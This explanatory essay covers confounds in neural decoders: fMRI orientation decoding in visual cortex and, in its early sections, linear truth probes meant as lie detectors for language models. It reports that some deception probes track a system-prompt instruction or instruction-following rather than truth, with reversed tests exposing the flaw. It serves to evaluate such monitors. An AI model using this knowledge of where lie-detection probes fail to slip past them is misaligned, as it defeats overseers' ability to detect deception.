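# Confounded decoders: what brain decoders and truth probes measure

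## What does a decoder show, and how can it be confounded?

A decoder is a statistical model that predicts a variable from recorded activity in a brain or an artificial neural network. Neuroscientists have used decoders to tell from a brain scan what kind of object a person was looking at, how a pattern of stripes was tilted, or whether a patient has Alzheimer's disease. Researchers who study language models, the networks behind chatbots, apply the same method to a model's internal activity and usually call the decoder a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic method as training a classifier to predict some linguistic property from the model's representations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio with the linear probe, which they tried on image-recognition networks, and says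 that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell applied it in 2023 to predict whether a statement is true. A reliable truth probe could serve as a lie detector for AI systems, which explains much of the interest in it.

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that successfully predicting a variable from recorded activity does not show that the activity represents that variable, because researchers rarely know which information a classifier relied on. They call the inference they reject the decoder's dictum. Their main example is the primary visual cortex (V1), whose neurons respond selectively to the orientation of edges. Decoders can predict orientation from scans of V1, but neuroscientists have proposed at least three accounts of what information those decoders use. If the question is hard to settle for V1, even with decades of single-cell recordings, it is unlikely to be easier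 for truth in a language model.

### What the decoder receives

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly. Active tissue receives more oxygenated blood, the oxygen slightly alters the local magnetic signal, and the scanner registers the change as the BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) signal. The scanner records this signal for each voxel, the smallest volume in the scan, typically 2 to 3 mm wide. A region of 200 voxels therefore yields 200 numbers each time a picture is presented, or one point in a 200-dimensional space. A single voxel often carries very little information. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) describes how the first orientation decoders combined slight biases from voxels across V1.

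A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), each layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds it back to the vector. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes the residual stream as the standard place to probe. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation vector, which in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers.

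The researcher has to choose which layer and token to record. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used short statements on topics such as cities and translations. For LLaMA-2-13B, they took the vector from layer 15 at the full stop that ends each statement, because their experiments suggested that information about the whole statement collects there. A network is easier to record than a brain because its vectors aren't affected by scanner noise or blood flow. But this offers little protection against confounds, most of which come from things that vary together in the data.

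### Training and testing

Most decoders in both fields are linear. Writing x for the list of recorded numbers, the decoder computes

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and predicts one class (say, "true") when the score is above zero and the other class when it is below. Training means choosing the weights w and the offset b from examples whose labels the researcher already has. The simplest method takes the average vector of the true statements, subtracts the average vector of the false ones, and uses the difference as w. Marks and Tegmark use this, and also a version that multiplies the difference by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), which corrects for noisy and overlapping features. Statisticians know that version as linear discriminant analysis. Logistic regression, the most common choice, adjusts w and b until the training labels are as probable as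 possible. When the labels are "true" and "false", the resulting w is a truth direction in activation space.

With enough voxels or activations, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones, so accuracy on the training examples means little. Researchers therefore test the classifier on held-out data. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) explains the usual procedure, k-fold cross-validation. Researchers divide the data into k equal parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until every part has served as the test set. Accuracy is the share of test examples the classifier labels correctly. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, the chance level, with two equally common classes and 2.5% with forty.

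Accuracy also depends on the threshold. A probe might rank every true statement above every false one and still be only 50% accurate if a change in text format pushed all its scores above the threshold. Studies of truth probes therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *Metrics reloaded* (2022) describes as the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false statement ranks above every true one. *Metrics reloaded* also warns that the AUROC can mislead when one class is rare. A lie detector with a high AUROC could still raise mostly false alarms if lies are uncommon.

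### Targets and confounds

The target variable is what the decoder is supposed to read. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) defines a confound as a variable that is not of primary interest, correlates with the target, and leaves a trace in the recorded data. For example, substance abuse is more common among people with schizophrenia and also affects grey matter, so a classifier meant to decode schizophrenia from images of grey matter could succeed by detecting substance abuse. Likewise, a classifier meant to decode substance abuse could succeed by detecting schizophrenia. For someone who only needs good predictions, as in steering a prosthetic arm, a confound may even be welcome. It becomes a problem when someone draws a conclusion about what the activity means.

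Some confounds are in the material itself. Photographs of faces and houses may differ in brightness or texture as well as in category. In text, the confound can be an instruction. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that several lie-detection probes were trained on data in which the system prompt, the instruction placed before a conversation, told the model either to be honest or to deceive. A probe could then sort the examples perfectly by detecting the instruction, regardless of the answer.

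Other confounds come from how the data are measured. Patients tend to move more in the scanner than healthy volunteers, and movement also varies with age, so Chyzhyk and colleagues warn that a supposed brain marker of ageing may actually measure head motion. In language models, the choice of token can introduce a similar confound. When Marks and Tegmark read the vector at a statement's last word instead of its full stop, the largest differences between statements sometimes reflected the word itself. Statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. Better pictures or sentences can remove a confound in the material, but they won't remove one caused by head motion.

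### A decoder with two features

A small calculation makes the effect of a confound exact. Let the target T be +1 or −1, equally often, and let the confound C also be +1 or −1. In the training data they always agree. The decoder receives two numbers:

feature 1 = 0.5T + noise

feature 2 = 2C + noise

Each feature has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Feature 1 weakly encodes the target, while feature 2 strongly encodes the confound, C, and is related to the target only through C.

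When T is +1 the features average (0.5, 2), and when T is −1 they average (−0.5, −2). The difference between the averages is (1, 4), so the weights are proportional to (0.5, 2). Because the noise is equal and independent, linear discriminant analysis gives the same direction, and so does logistic regression with enough data. By symmetry the offset b is zero. Putting the features into the score gives

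score = 0.5 × feature 1 + 2 × feature 2 = 0.25T + 4C + noise

where the noise now has variance 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 and a standard deviation of about 2.06.

On held-out data of the same kind, C equals T and the score averages 4.25 on the correct side of zero. This is 2.06 standard deviations from zero, so about 98% of cases are classified correctly. If C always equals −T instead, the score averages 3.75 on the wrong side and only about 3% of cases are classified correctly. If C is independent of T, it equals T in half the cases and −T in the other half, so accuracy is about 51%. Feature 1 alone, whose average is half a standard deviation from zero, would give 69% accuracy in all three situations.

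| Test data | Accuracy, both features | AUROC, both features | Accuracy, feature 1 alone | AUROC, feature 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C agrees with T | 98% | 0.998 | 69% | 0.76 |
| C independent of T | 51% | 0.53 | 69% | 0.76 |
| C reversed | 3% | 0.005 | 69% | 0.76 |

As long as T and C agree, weighting each feature by the strength of its signal is the best way to predict the label, so training worked correctly here. Training a decoder for C would have produced the same weights, because the two sets of labels are identical. Feature 2 alone would give 97.7%, so the target contributes almost nothing to the result.

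A stronger target signal does not necessarily stop a probe from using correlated features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, consider a case in which the target's own features separate the two classes perfectly, so other features cannot improve accuracy. They prove that a classifier with the widest possible margin between the classes still gives weight to the correlated features if those features separate the training examples nearest the boundary, because using them widens the margin. Logistic regression on perfectly separable data approaches the same solution if training runs long enough, so the result applies to ordinary probes too.

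The bottom row of the table is a reversed test, which uses data where the confound points the opposite way from the target. Von Klinski and colleagues built such tests for truth probes. One probe, which Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave had developed from pairs of truthful and dishonest replies, reached an AUROC of 0.906 at separating an ordinary assistant's true answers from false answers by characters such as a flat-earther. The reversed test paired true answers that disobeyed an instruction with false answers that obeyed it. For example, it asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then paired "(13)" with "[11]". The same probe scored 0.032, which means that it nearly always ranked the wrong answer higher. Many things could have lowered the score to 0.5, but a score near zero is much harder to explain unless it follows compliance with the instruction, or something very close to it.

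### What held-out accuracy leaves open

The 98% in the example came from cases the classifier was not trained on, and the confound was present in all of them. Held-out testing guards against fitting noise, but it cannot reveal a confound that the training and test data share.

A dispute over electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from the scalp, shows how large the effect can be. Concetto Spampinato and colleagues showed six people 2,000 photographs from 40 categories, with all 50 pictures of a category in one unbroken block, and reported 82.9% accuracy on held-out trials. Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Training on the test set?* that every test trial came from the same block as many training trials. EEG signals drift slowly, so a classifier could recognise the block from the drift without using the picture. Several classifiers still reached about 90% on the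 released data from a single millisecond of signal, taken at a random moment while the picture was on the screen. Accuracy fell to chance when Li and colleagues kept whole blocks out of training. But each person had seen each category in only one block, so this test was harder in another way, because the classifier also had to transfer from one person's brain to another's. Their own recordings are stronger evidence. Accuracy was at chance when the categories appeared in random order, and rose to the level of the original data when they relabelled those same trials by block.

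The original team disputes the diagnosis. *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) reports only small temporal correlations in the first dataset and near-chance accuracy for the blank intervals between blocks. It attributes Li and colleagues' result to overlong sessions and to training separately for each subject. This reply bears on how much drift contributed to the 82.9%, but the test is still confounded because each category had only one block and the held-out trials came from those same blocks, so a classifier could score well by identifying the block rather than the category.

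Language-model probes show a similar drop in accuracy on unfamiliar data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a widely used test of truthfulness. The probe scored 82% on held-out questions from TruthfulQA and averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where chance was 50%. The other datasets were apparently not much harder for the model itself, which scored about 63% on both TruthfulQA and the others when asked directly whether an answer was correct.

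The activity can still carry the target when a confounded decoder fails. In the example, feature 1 carries T at 69% in every row of the table, including the one where the decoder is wrong 97% of the time. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found the same pattern in probes that predict whether a model's output is correct. Probes trained on a different task did badly, but linear probes trained and tested within each dataset could still do well, so the information was present but its relation to the activations had changed. In von Klinski and colleagues' brackets test, a linear probe trained on different data also ranked every correct answer above every wrong one in the same model.

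A decoder's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent. De-Wit and colleagues give the example of a sparse code, in which only a very few neurons respond to each category. Other parts of the brain could use such a code, but the BOLD signal of a whole voxel might hardly change.

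## How can fMRI reveal orientation when voxels are wider than orientation columns?

Neurons in V1 that respond best to the same orientation lie together in narrow columns, and neighbouring columns prefer slightly different orientations. *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain* (Kamitani and Tong, 2005) gives the width of a column in monkeys as 0.3 to 0.5 mm. In humans, a complete set of orientations fits into a patch of V1 about 2 mm by 2 mm, according to *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns* (Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues, 2011). A voxel 3 mm wide therefore pools neurons of every preference. If it pooled them evenly, every orientation would produce the same signal and no decoder could distinguish them.

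Yet Kamitani and Tong (2005) decoded orientation with 3 mm voxels, and so did Haynes and Rees (2005) in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, published in the same journal issue.

### The two experiments

Kamitani and Tong showed four people a ring-shaped grating, a pattern of parallel stripes, at one of eight orientations spaced 22.5° apart. The grating flashed on and off for 16 seconds at each orientation, and its stripes shifted at random with every flash, so the brightness of any single point carried no information about orientation. A linear classifier learned from 400 voxels in V1 and the neighbouring area V2, then predicted the orientation in runs not used for training. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 17.9°, 21.0°, 22.2° and 31.2° for the four people, compared with about 53° for guessing. Most mistakes fell on a neighbouring orientation.

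Kamitani and Tong tested whether eye movements could have produced this result. If people's eyes drifted along the stripes, each orientation would shift the image across V1 differently. They showed gratings with independent orientations in the left and right halves of the visual field. Each hemisphere receives input from the opposite half, and its activity predicted the grating in that half with 96.1% accuracy and the other grating with only 54.9%, where chance was 50%. An eye movement shifts both halves of the image together, so it cannot explain the difference.

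Haynes and Rees showed four people gratings tilted 45° to the left or right and recorded from V1. Their classifier identified the orientation from a single brain image with about 80% accuracy. The most informative single voxel gave about 60%, and accuracy levelled off once the classifier had 20 to 50 voxels. In a second experiment, they flashed the grating for 17 milliseconds at a time between masking patterns. The participants could not report its orientation (50.3% correct), but the classifier still reached about 57%.

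### The column-sampling account

Both teams offered the same explanation. Columns are somewhat irregular, so a voxel will usually contain a little more of one preference than another. Suppose a voxel contains 100 small clusters of neurons and each cluster favours left or right tilt at random. The average split would be 50 to 50, but 55 to 45 would be common. A voxel with 55 clusters favouring left tilt responds slightly more to left-tilted stripes, while the next voxel may respond slightly more to right-tilted ones. The columns stay in place, so each voxel keeps its bias from trial to trial and a classifier can learn it.

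The classifier has to weight each voxel by its orientation preference, because voxels with opposite preferences cancel in a plain average. Haynes and Rees found no difference between the two gratings when they averaged over V1. With suitable weights, the separation between two orientations grows with the square root of the number of voxels, if the voxels are equally informative and their noise is independent. If one voxel gives 60% accuracy, ten such voxels give 79% and fifty give 96%. Real voxels share noise, and most are less informative than the best one, which is probably why accuracy in their experiment stopped rising at 80%.

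Kamitani and Tong tested the idea with a simulation in which 100 voxels sampled a row of 100,000 columns. They moved the voxels slightly between trials to imitate small head movements. When the preferred orientation changed from column to column in perfectly regular steps, decoding was poor. When they added some random variation to the steps, the simulated decoder performed much like the real decoder. Haynes and Rees ran a simulation based on published maps of monkey V1 and also found that voxels of this size should have a moderate orientation bias. The simulations show that uneven sampling of columns could have produced the results, but so could anything else that gave voxels small, stable biases.

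Both teams considered one alternative, the radial bias, which is a stronger response to orientations that point towards the centre of gaze. Some earlier studies had found this bias. Left-tilted stripes point towards the centre in the upper left and lower right of the picture, and right-tilted stripes do so in the other two quarters. V1 forms a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring places in view, so a radial bias would make the two gratings raise activity in different quarters of the map. That pattern is many millimetres across, and a decoder could read it without any information about columns.

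Haynes and Rees found no difference between the parts of V1 stimulated by radial stripes and the parts stimulated by tangential stripes, which run at right angles to radial ones. Kamitani and Tong sorted their voxels into 16 sectors around the centre of gaze and set the average response of each sector to the same value on every trial. The mean error rose only from 22.7° to 26.7°, so they concluded that most of the information came from local variation.

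That correction may have been too weak. Suppose two voxels in one sector share a radial preference, but one responds more strongly to everything. Radial stripes raise their signals by 1 and 3 units, and tangential stripes lower them by 1 and 3. Subtracting the sector average leaves −1 and +1 for radial stripes, and +1 and −1 for tangential ones. A classifier can still tell the two orientations apart using only the radial bias. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (Alink, Walther and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in studies that filter out coarse patterns.

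### Claims about fine-scale codes, and the smoothing test

If the column-sampling account were right, an ordinary scanner could pick up patterns finer than its own voxels. Kamitani and Tong suggested using the method to study selectivity for colour and motion, and feature tuning in other senses and in the motor system, to help connect animal recordings with human imaging. Many later fMRI studies used similar methods throughout the brain. Freeman and colleagues wrote that V1 had become the standard example of fMRI detecting patterns smaller than a voxel, and they warned against assuming the same elsewhere. In a review the year after their experiment, *Decoding mental states from brain activity in humans*, Haynes and Rees (2006) extended "brain reading" to covert attitudes and lie detection. Claims that another brain area has a fine-scale code for a feature depended on the column-sampling account,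 but this proposal didn't, because a lie detector only has to predict well.

In 2010 the neuroscientist Hans Op de Beeck challenged the account by testing the effect of smoothing, which replaces each voxel's value with a weighted average of that voxel and its neighbours. If decoders rely on fine differences between adjacent voxels, blurring those differences should make decoding worse. Op de Beeck reported that it did not. He argued that orientation decoding might rely entirely on coarse patterns, with no contribution from columns.

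*fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps* (Alink, Krugliak and colleagues, 2013) explains a problem with this inference. Smoothing can shrink fine detail without removing it. Suppose two voxels have readings a and b, and smoothing turns them into 0.75a + 0.25b and 0.25a + 0.75b. This halves both the difference between them, a − b, and the noise in that difference. A linear decoder can compensate by doubling the weight it puts on the difference. Unchanged accuracy after smoothing is therefore compatible with either a fine or a coarse source. Some classifiers, including the common support vector machine, do lose accuracy after smoothing, because in practice they rely more on the features that vary most.

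Jascha Swisher and colleagues, also in 2010, found evidence that seemed to favour columns. Smoothing lowered their decoding accuracy, and the decoder still worked after they filtered out the coarse patterns. Freeman and colleagues then applied both filters when decoding a variable unrelated to columns, the position of a checkerboard wedge around the centre of gaze. Accuracy changed almost as it had for orientation. V1 represents position in a large, smooth map, but the map reverses direction at the border of V1 and lies on a folded surface, so it produces fine detail as well as coarse. Alink and colleagues objected in 2013 that the wedge had sharp edges, which would add more fine detail. Either way, filtering could not show whether the signal came from columns or from a map.

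### Freeman and colleagues' orientation map

Freeman and colleagues looked for the coarse map directly. In their main experiment, three people, all co-authors, watched a ring-shaped grating turn through 16 orientations, staying at each for 1.5 seconds and completing a cycle in 24 seconds. A voxel with an orientation preference should respond more strongly once per cycle, and the timing of that peak gives its preferred orientation. The blood response lags behind the neurons by several seconds, so the researchers turned the grating clockwise in half the runs and anticlockwise in the other half to cancel the lag. The voxels were 2 mm wide.

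In a separate session, a pair of checkerboard wedges on opposite sides of the centre of gaze rotated around the same ring on the same timetable. The timing of a voxel's peak response gave its angular position, the direction from the centre of gaze to the place the voxel responds to. For example, a voxel that responds to places directly above the centre has a vertical angular position, so a radial bias would make it prefer vertical stripes.

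Preferred orientation and angular position tended to match. The correlation across voxels was 0.52 for the three people together and between 0.40 and 0.65 for each person. The average offset between the two maps was at most 9° in each person. Among the half of the voxels with the clearest responses, the correlation rose to 0.78. The map was hard to see near the centre of gaze, where fMRI signals are weaker. It was still present when the researchers blurred the edges of the ring, although researchers later disagreed about what the edges contribute.

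To test whether this map was enough for decoding, Freeman and colleagues grouped voxels by angular position and averaged the responses within each group. Each group can include voxels that are far apart, so averaging should remove any idiosyncratic bias from columns while keeping the map. A decoder using these averages stayed well above chance even with very few groups. When the researchers grouped the same voxels at random, accuracy fell to chance as the groups grew.

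To test whether decoding depended on the map, the researchers removed the map from the orientation data. For each voxel, they fitted the amplitude of a sine wave that peaked at the time given by the voxel's angular position, then subtracted that wave. This removes any sinusoidal response that follows the radial bias. Accuracy at picking the right orientation out of 16 dropped from 54% to 20%. When they instead removed waves with randomly reassigned timing, accuracy fell only to 43%, so most of the loss came from removing the map.

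But 20% is about three times the chance level of 6.25%. Freeman and colleagues had expected accuracy to stay somewhat above chance, because noise in the measured map would prevent them from removing it completely. To estimate how far above, they had two people repeat the wedge session. They added noise so that decoding started at the same accuracy as for orientation, then removed the first session's position map from the second session's data. The map was the only plausible source of information in these data, so any remaining accuracy above chance had to come from imperfect removal. The 20% for orientation fell within the range this comparison produced. They concluded that the map was necessary for decoding orientation and that any contribution from columns was negligible.

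The test with averaged groups is the stronger of the two because it shows that a coarse map is enough for decoding. Successful decoding at this resolution is therefore no longer evidence that the scanner picks up columns. The coarse map is a confound for the claim that the decoder reads a fine-scale code, but not for the question of whether V1 responses depend on orientation, since a radial bias is a real response to orientation.

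The map could also explain one of Kamitani and Tong's results. They had trained decoders on one day and tested them on the same two people 31 and 40 days later, and the errors barely changed (18.9° and 21.7°). They took this as a sign that the patterns were physiologically stable. Freeman and colleagues argued that this stability is evidence against columns as the source of the signal, because small biases from columns would probably change between sessions, while a map spread over the whole of V1 would stay the same.

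### Spirals and opposite preferences

The claim that decoding needs the radial map has held up less well. Alink and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 people, using 2 mm voxels, while they viewed spirals and gratings. At every point, the edges of one spiral were tilted 45° clockwise from the radial direction and those of the other 45° anticlockwise, so a voxel with only a radial preference would respond equally to both. A decoder using V1 still distinguished the spirals with 69% accuracy, compared with 77% for left-tilted and right-tilted gratings.

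A coarse map could still distinguish the two spirals. In the middle of each quarter of the visual field, one spiral has vertical edges and the other has horizontal ones, so a general preference for vertical would separate them. Alink and colleagues found such a preference, and Freeman and colleagues reported one in a 2013 follow-up. In Alink and colleagues' data, the vertical and radial preferences changed the signal by only about 0.02%, while every pattern raised it by more than 2%.

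Alink and colleagues also cut each pair of pictures into 36 tiles and swapped every other tile between the two. The new pictures looked alike overall, but their orientations were still at right angles at every point. Decoding accuracy was 64% for the swapped gratings and 62% for the swapped spirals. The radial and vertical preferences were about a tenth as strong as with the original pictures, which suggests that they partly depend on seeing a coherent pattern, perhaps through feedback from higher visual areas. Small eye movements across the tiles could also have weakened them.

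In 2017, Alink and colleagues analysed the same scans in a more decisive way. As the two-voxel example showed, differences in how strongly voxels respond can make a coarse map look like fine detail, but they cannot reverse a voxel's preference. If the radial map were the only source, no voxel in a small patch of V1 should reliably prefer tangential stripes. They took the patch representing the middle of each quarter of the visual field, where one grating is radial and the other tangential, and sorted its voxels by preference using only the training data. They then decoded the gratings from each group of voxels alone, and did the same for spirals, with voxels sorted by vertical or horizontal preference.

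| Voxels used | Gratings | Spirals |
|---|---|---|
| All voxels in the patches | 74% | 68% |
| Only those preferring radial (gratings) or vertical (spirals) | 75% | 68% |
| Only those preferring tangential (gratings) or horizontal (spirals) | 63% | 56% |

Noise will make some voxels seem to prefer tangential stripes in the training data even if they don't. A classifier trained on such voxels would learn the wrong preference and do no better than chance on new data, and probably worse. The 63% accuracy is therefore good evidence that some voxels do prefer tangential stripes, close to others that prefer radial ones. The 56% accuracy for horizontal preferences is much weaker evidence, although it was statistically above chance. The radial bias was also present, with 56.1% of voxels preferring radial stripes and 43.9% tangential ones.

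Studies also disagree about whether small shifts in position reduce decoding accuracy. In their 2013 follow-up, Freeman and colleagues moved the scanner's sampling grid by 1 mm between training and test runs and found no loss of accuracy, which suggests that the signal has a coarse source. When Alink and colleagues shifted their images by 1 mm, accuracy fell for four of the six groups of voxels in the table. However, they shifted the images after scanning by averaging adjacent voxels, which blurs the data, so the two tests are not equivalent.

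### How the cycling design mixed time with orientation

These results left open why Freeman and colleagues had found nothing beyond the map. In *Radial bias is not necessary for orientation decoding* (2016), Pratte, Sy and colleagues, including Frank Tong, who co-wrote the original decoding study, traced this to the design of the experiment. They first repeated that experiment with four people and got the same result. After they removed the map, accuracy was 26%, no higher than the comparison level from the wedge data.

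Pratte and colleagues then argued that the comparison level was too high. The wedges had sharp edges, so a voxel's response rose and fell more abruptly than a sine wave. Subtracting one sine wave therefore left much of the information about position. The response to the turning grating was close to a sine wave, so the same subtraction removed its radial part more completely. When they also subtracted the faster waves that made up the rest of the wedge response, the comparison level dropped and orientation decoding clearly exceeded it. They got the same result without the extra subtraction when they showed other participants wedges whose contrast faded gradually at the sides.

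The second problem was the speed of the cycle. The blood response blurs neural activity over several seconds. In Freeman and colleagues' design, the grating turned through 180° in 24 seconds, or 7.5° per second, so a six-second blur would cover 45° of orientation. A voxel that samples columns unevenly might respond most strongly to two separate orientations, and blurring can merge the two peaks into one. A voxel with a single broad peak, as the radial bias predicts, loses much less signal. The design therefore tended to erase the kind of signal that would have been evidence against the map explanation. Pratte and colleagues slowed the cycle to 72 seconds, which cuts the same blur to 15°. After they removed the map, orientation decoding was again above the comparison level, this time with the original sharp-edged wedges.

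Pratte and colleagues also ran an experiment without a cycle, showing one randomly chosen orientation for 16 seconds at a time. A response curve with more than one peak fitted about two thirds of the voxels in V1 better than a curve with a single peak did. These voxels were spread throughout V1, so their multiple peaks are hard to attribute to the radial bias, or even to the radial bias combined with a vertical preference near the centre of gaze. But removing the radial bias lowered accuracy considerably in the cycling experiments, so their data suggest that it is a major source of the signal, though not the only one.

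None of this shows that the remaining information comes from columns. Alink and colleagues say in the 2017 paper that voxels with opposite preferences do not mean that standard fMRI can measure columns. The preferences might instead come from veins that drain more blood from some columns than from others. Pratte and colleagues expect columns to contribute, since scanners with much higher resolution have imaged them directly in humans, but they leave open how much columns contribute at ordinary resolution.

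Some uses of orientation decoding don't depend on where the orientation signal comes from. Kamitani and Tong trained a decoder on single gratings, then showed people two overlaid gratings and asked them to attend to one. The decoder identified the attended orientation in nearly 80% of trials, although the image was the same whichever grating people attended to. Freeman and colleagues accept this as evidence that attention changes the response of visual cortex, because the conclusion holds whether the decoder uses signals from columns or from a coarse map.

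## Did the decoders respond to the edge of the picture?

The radial map that Freeman and colleagues found had weakened the case for columns. In *Orientation decoding in human visual cortex* (2014), Thomas Carlson questioned whether the map was a real response to orientation at all. He simulated voxels that each pooled V1-like filters and gave every orientation equal weight, so no voxel had an orientation preference. The simulated activity still changed with the orientation of the grating, enough for a decoder to use, because of the edge of the picture. Many decoding studies show gratings inside a ring, and Carlson's filters gave a larger average response where the stripes met the edge of the ring at a right angle. Softening the edge did not remove the effect.

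In *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* (2018), Roth, Heeger and Merriam explained the effect mathematically, tested it in people and named it vignetting. Heeger and Merriam had also worked on the 2011 study that found the radial map. V1 neurons are selective for orientation, but because of vignetting, the decoders may not have relied on that selectivity.

### How a frame changes the response

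Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who reviewed the paper by Roth and colleagues for *eLife*, offered a simple way to picture the effect. Each V1 cell responds to a small part of the visual field, its receptive field, so cells at the border of a grating respond to the edge as well as to the stripes. An edge parallel to the stripes excites cells that prefer the same orientation as the stripes, but if the edge is at a right angle to them, it also excites cells that prefer its own orientation. A voxel that pools all of these cells can then give a larger signal.

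The mathematical explanation is more general and doesn't require a sharp edge. Any image is a sum of simple gratings, each with an orientation and a spatial frequency (the number of stripes per degree of visual angle). The Fourier transform gives the energy each grating contributes. An endless grating has all its energy at one orientation and one spatial frequency. Multiplying it by a frame convolves the two Fourier transforms, which spreads the energy to neighbouring orientations and frequencies. For a straight edge, the spread runs only at right angles to the edge.

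Take vertical stripes with a spatial frequency of 1 cycle per degree. Their brightness changes from left to right but not from top to bottom, so their position in the Fourier transform is (1, 0). Now consider the energy that an edge moves by 0.5 in either direction:

- A vertical edge, parallel to the stripes, moves it to (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). The orientation is still vertical, but the spatial frequency is off by 50%.
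- A horizontal edge, which crosses the stripes, moves it to (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The orientation tilts by about 27°, but the spatial frequency is √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, which is off by only 12%.

A voxel pools neurons of every orientation, so a change in tilt doesn't affect its response. But neurons in the same part of V1 tend to prefer similar spatial frequencies, so a change in frequency does. Suppose the voxel's sensitivity to spatial frequency follows a normal curve centred on 1 cycle per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Its sensitivity is then 89% of its peak for the energy moved by the horizontal edge and 14% for the energy moved by the vertical edge. The voxel therefore responds more when the edge crosses the stripes, although it has no orientation preference.

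At the top of a ring the edge is horizontal, so a voxel there seems to prefer vertical stripes. At the right-hand side the edge is vertical, so a voxel there seems to prefer horizontal stripes. In both places the apparently preferred stripes point towards the centre of gaze, as they would with a radial bias.

Gardner and Merriam (2021) argue in *Population Models, Not Analyses, of Human Neuroscience Measurements* that single neurons should show the opposite pattern. A typical V1 receptive field is longer along the neuron's preferred orientation than across it. The neuron's response therefore drops less when spatial frequency changes than when tilt changes, so it should respond most when the edge runs parallel to the stripes, which is a tangential preference. Pooling neurons with all preferred orientations turns this into a radial preference.

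Pooling cells with round receptive fields gives the same result, so a decoder could succeed in a region where no cell is selective for orientation. The lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays signals from the eye to the cortex, contains many cells with round receptive fields, and researchers have decoded orientation from fMRI of the LGN using gratings in a ring. Gardner and Merriam conclude that successful orientation decoding is evidence of tuning for spatial frequency, not for orientation. That is too strong as a general rule, because they also list other possible sources of orientation information.

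### Rings and wedges

Clifford and Mannion suggested in 2015 that the effect in Carlson's simulation was an artefact of his model. Roth and colleagues therefore built their own model from a standard set of filters that covers all positions, orientations and spatial frequencies evenly. They gave it the same gratings that Freeman and colleagues had used and added up the responses across orientations, which should have removed any orientation preference. The output still showed a radial bias.

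The model also predicts that changing the frame should change a voxel's preferred orientation, which would not be expected from a true radial bias. Roth and colleagues multiplied the grating by a second pattern of either concentric rings or wedges pointing towards the centre of gaze. Stripes that cross the boundaries of the rings at right angles are radial, because those boundaries run around the centre, while stripes that cross the boundaries of the wedges at right angles are tangential, because those run towards it. A voxel's preferred orientation should therefore differ by 90° between the two frames.

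Thirteen people took part, five in a 3-tesla scanner with voxels 2 to 2.5 mm wide and eight in a 7-tesla scanner with voxels 1.2 or 0.9 mm wide. The grating went through the same cycle of orientations as in the 2011 study while the frame of rings or wedges stayed still. The frame therefore could not by itself make the signal rise and fall with the cycle, so any such change had to come from the orientation of the grating or from its interaction with the frame.

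Voxels preferred radial stripes with the rings and tangential stripes with the wedges, and the preferences of individual voxels shifted by 90°, as predicted. The smaller voxels gave the same result. Each one pools fewer columns, so any signal from the columns should have been stronger, but Roth and colleagues found no sign of one.

They then ran a reversed test, training a decoder on responses to one frame and testing it on responses to the other. Accuracy fell below chance, but it had little room to fall because chance with 16 orientations is only 6.25%. They got a more informative result by rotating the orientation labels for the wedges by 90°. The decoder then performed well above chance and almost as well as when they trained and tested it on the same frame. Its earlier errors had therefore been systematic, like those of the truth probe that ranked wrong answers above right ones in the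 brackets test.

The small remaining gap in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.046). One possible reason for the gap is that both pictures had the same inner and outer borders, so voxels near those borders should not have changed their preference. Another is that some of the activity depended on orientation regardless of the frame. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

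Roth and colleagues also used the model to predict each voxel's preferred orientation from the part of the visual field it responds to. The correlation between predicted and measured preferences was 0.26 for rings and 0.20 for wedges. An earlier draft concluded from this that vignetting was "a primary source" of the coarse bias. One reviewer called that claim bold for correlations of this size. Kriegeskorte added that even a terrible model can explain a tiny part of the data with high statistical significance, and that the paper neither compared several models nor estimated how well a perfect model could do given the noise. Roth and colleagues removed the sentence.

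The objection is fair, but noise would have lowered the correlations, because the researchers had to estimate each voxel's receptive field and preferred orientation and align scans from different days. The 90° shift is better evidence for vignetting, because it doesn't depend on how precisely the model predicts single voxels.

*Visual working memories are abstractions of percepts* later used the same frames to study memory. Sixteen people either looked at framed gratings or held their orientation in mind. Decoders trained on one frame failed on the other in visual cortex while people were looking, but worked across frames while people were remembering. The paper interprets this as evidence that memory keeps the orientation and drops the effect of the frame. The result also shows that a decoder can pass the cross-frame test when the activity carries orientation in a form that doesn't depend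 on the frame.

### Why blurring the edge did not remove the confound

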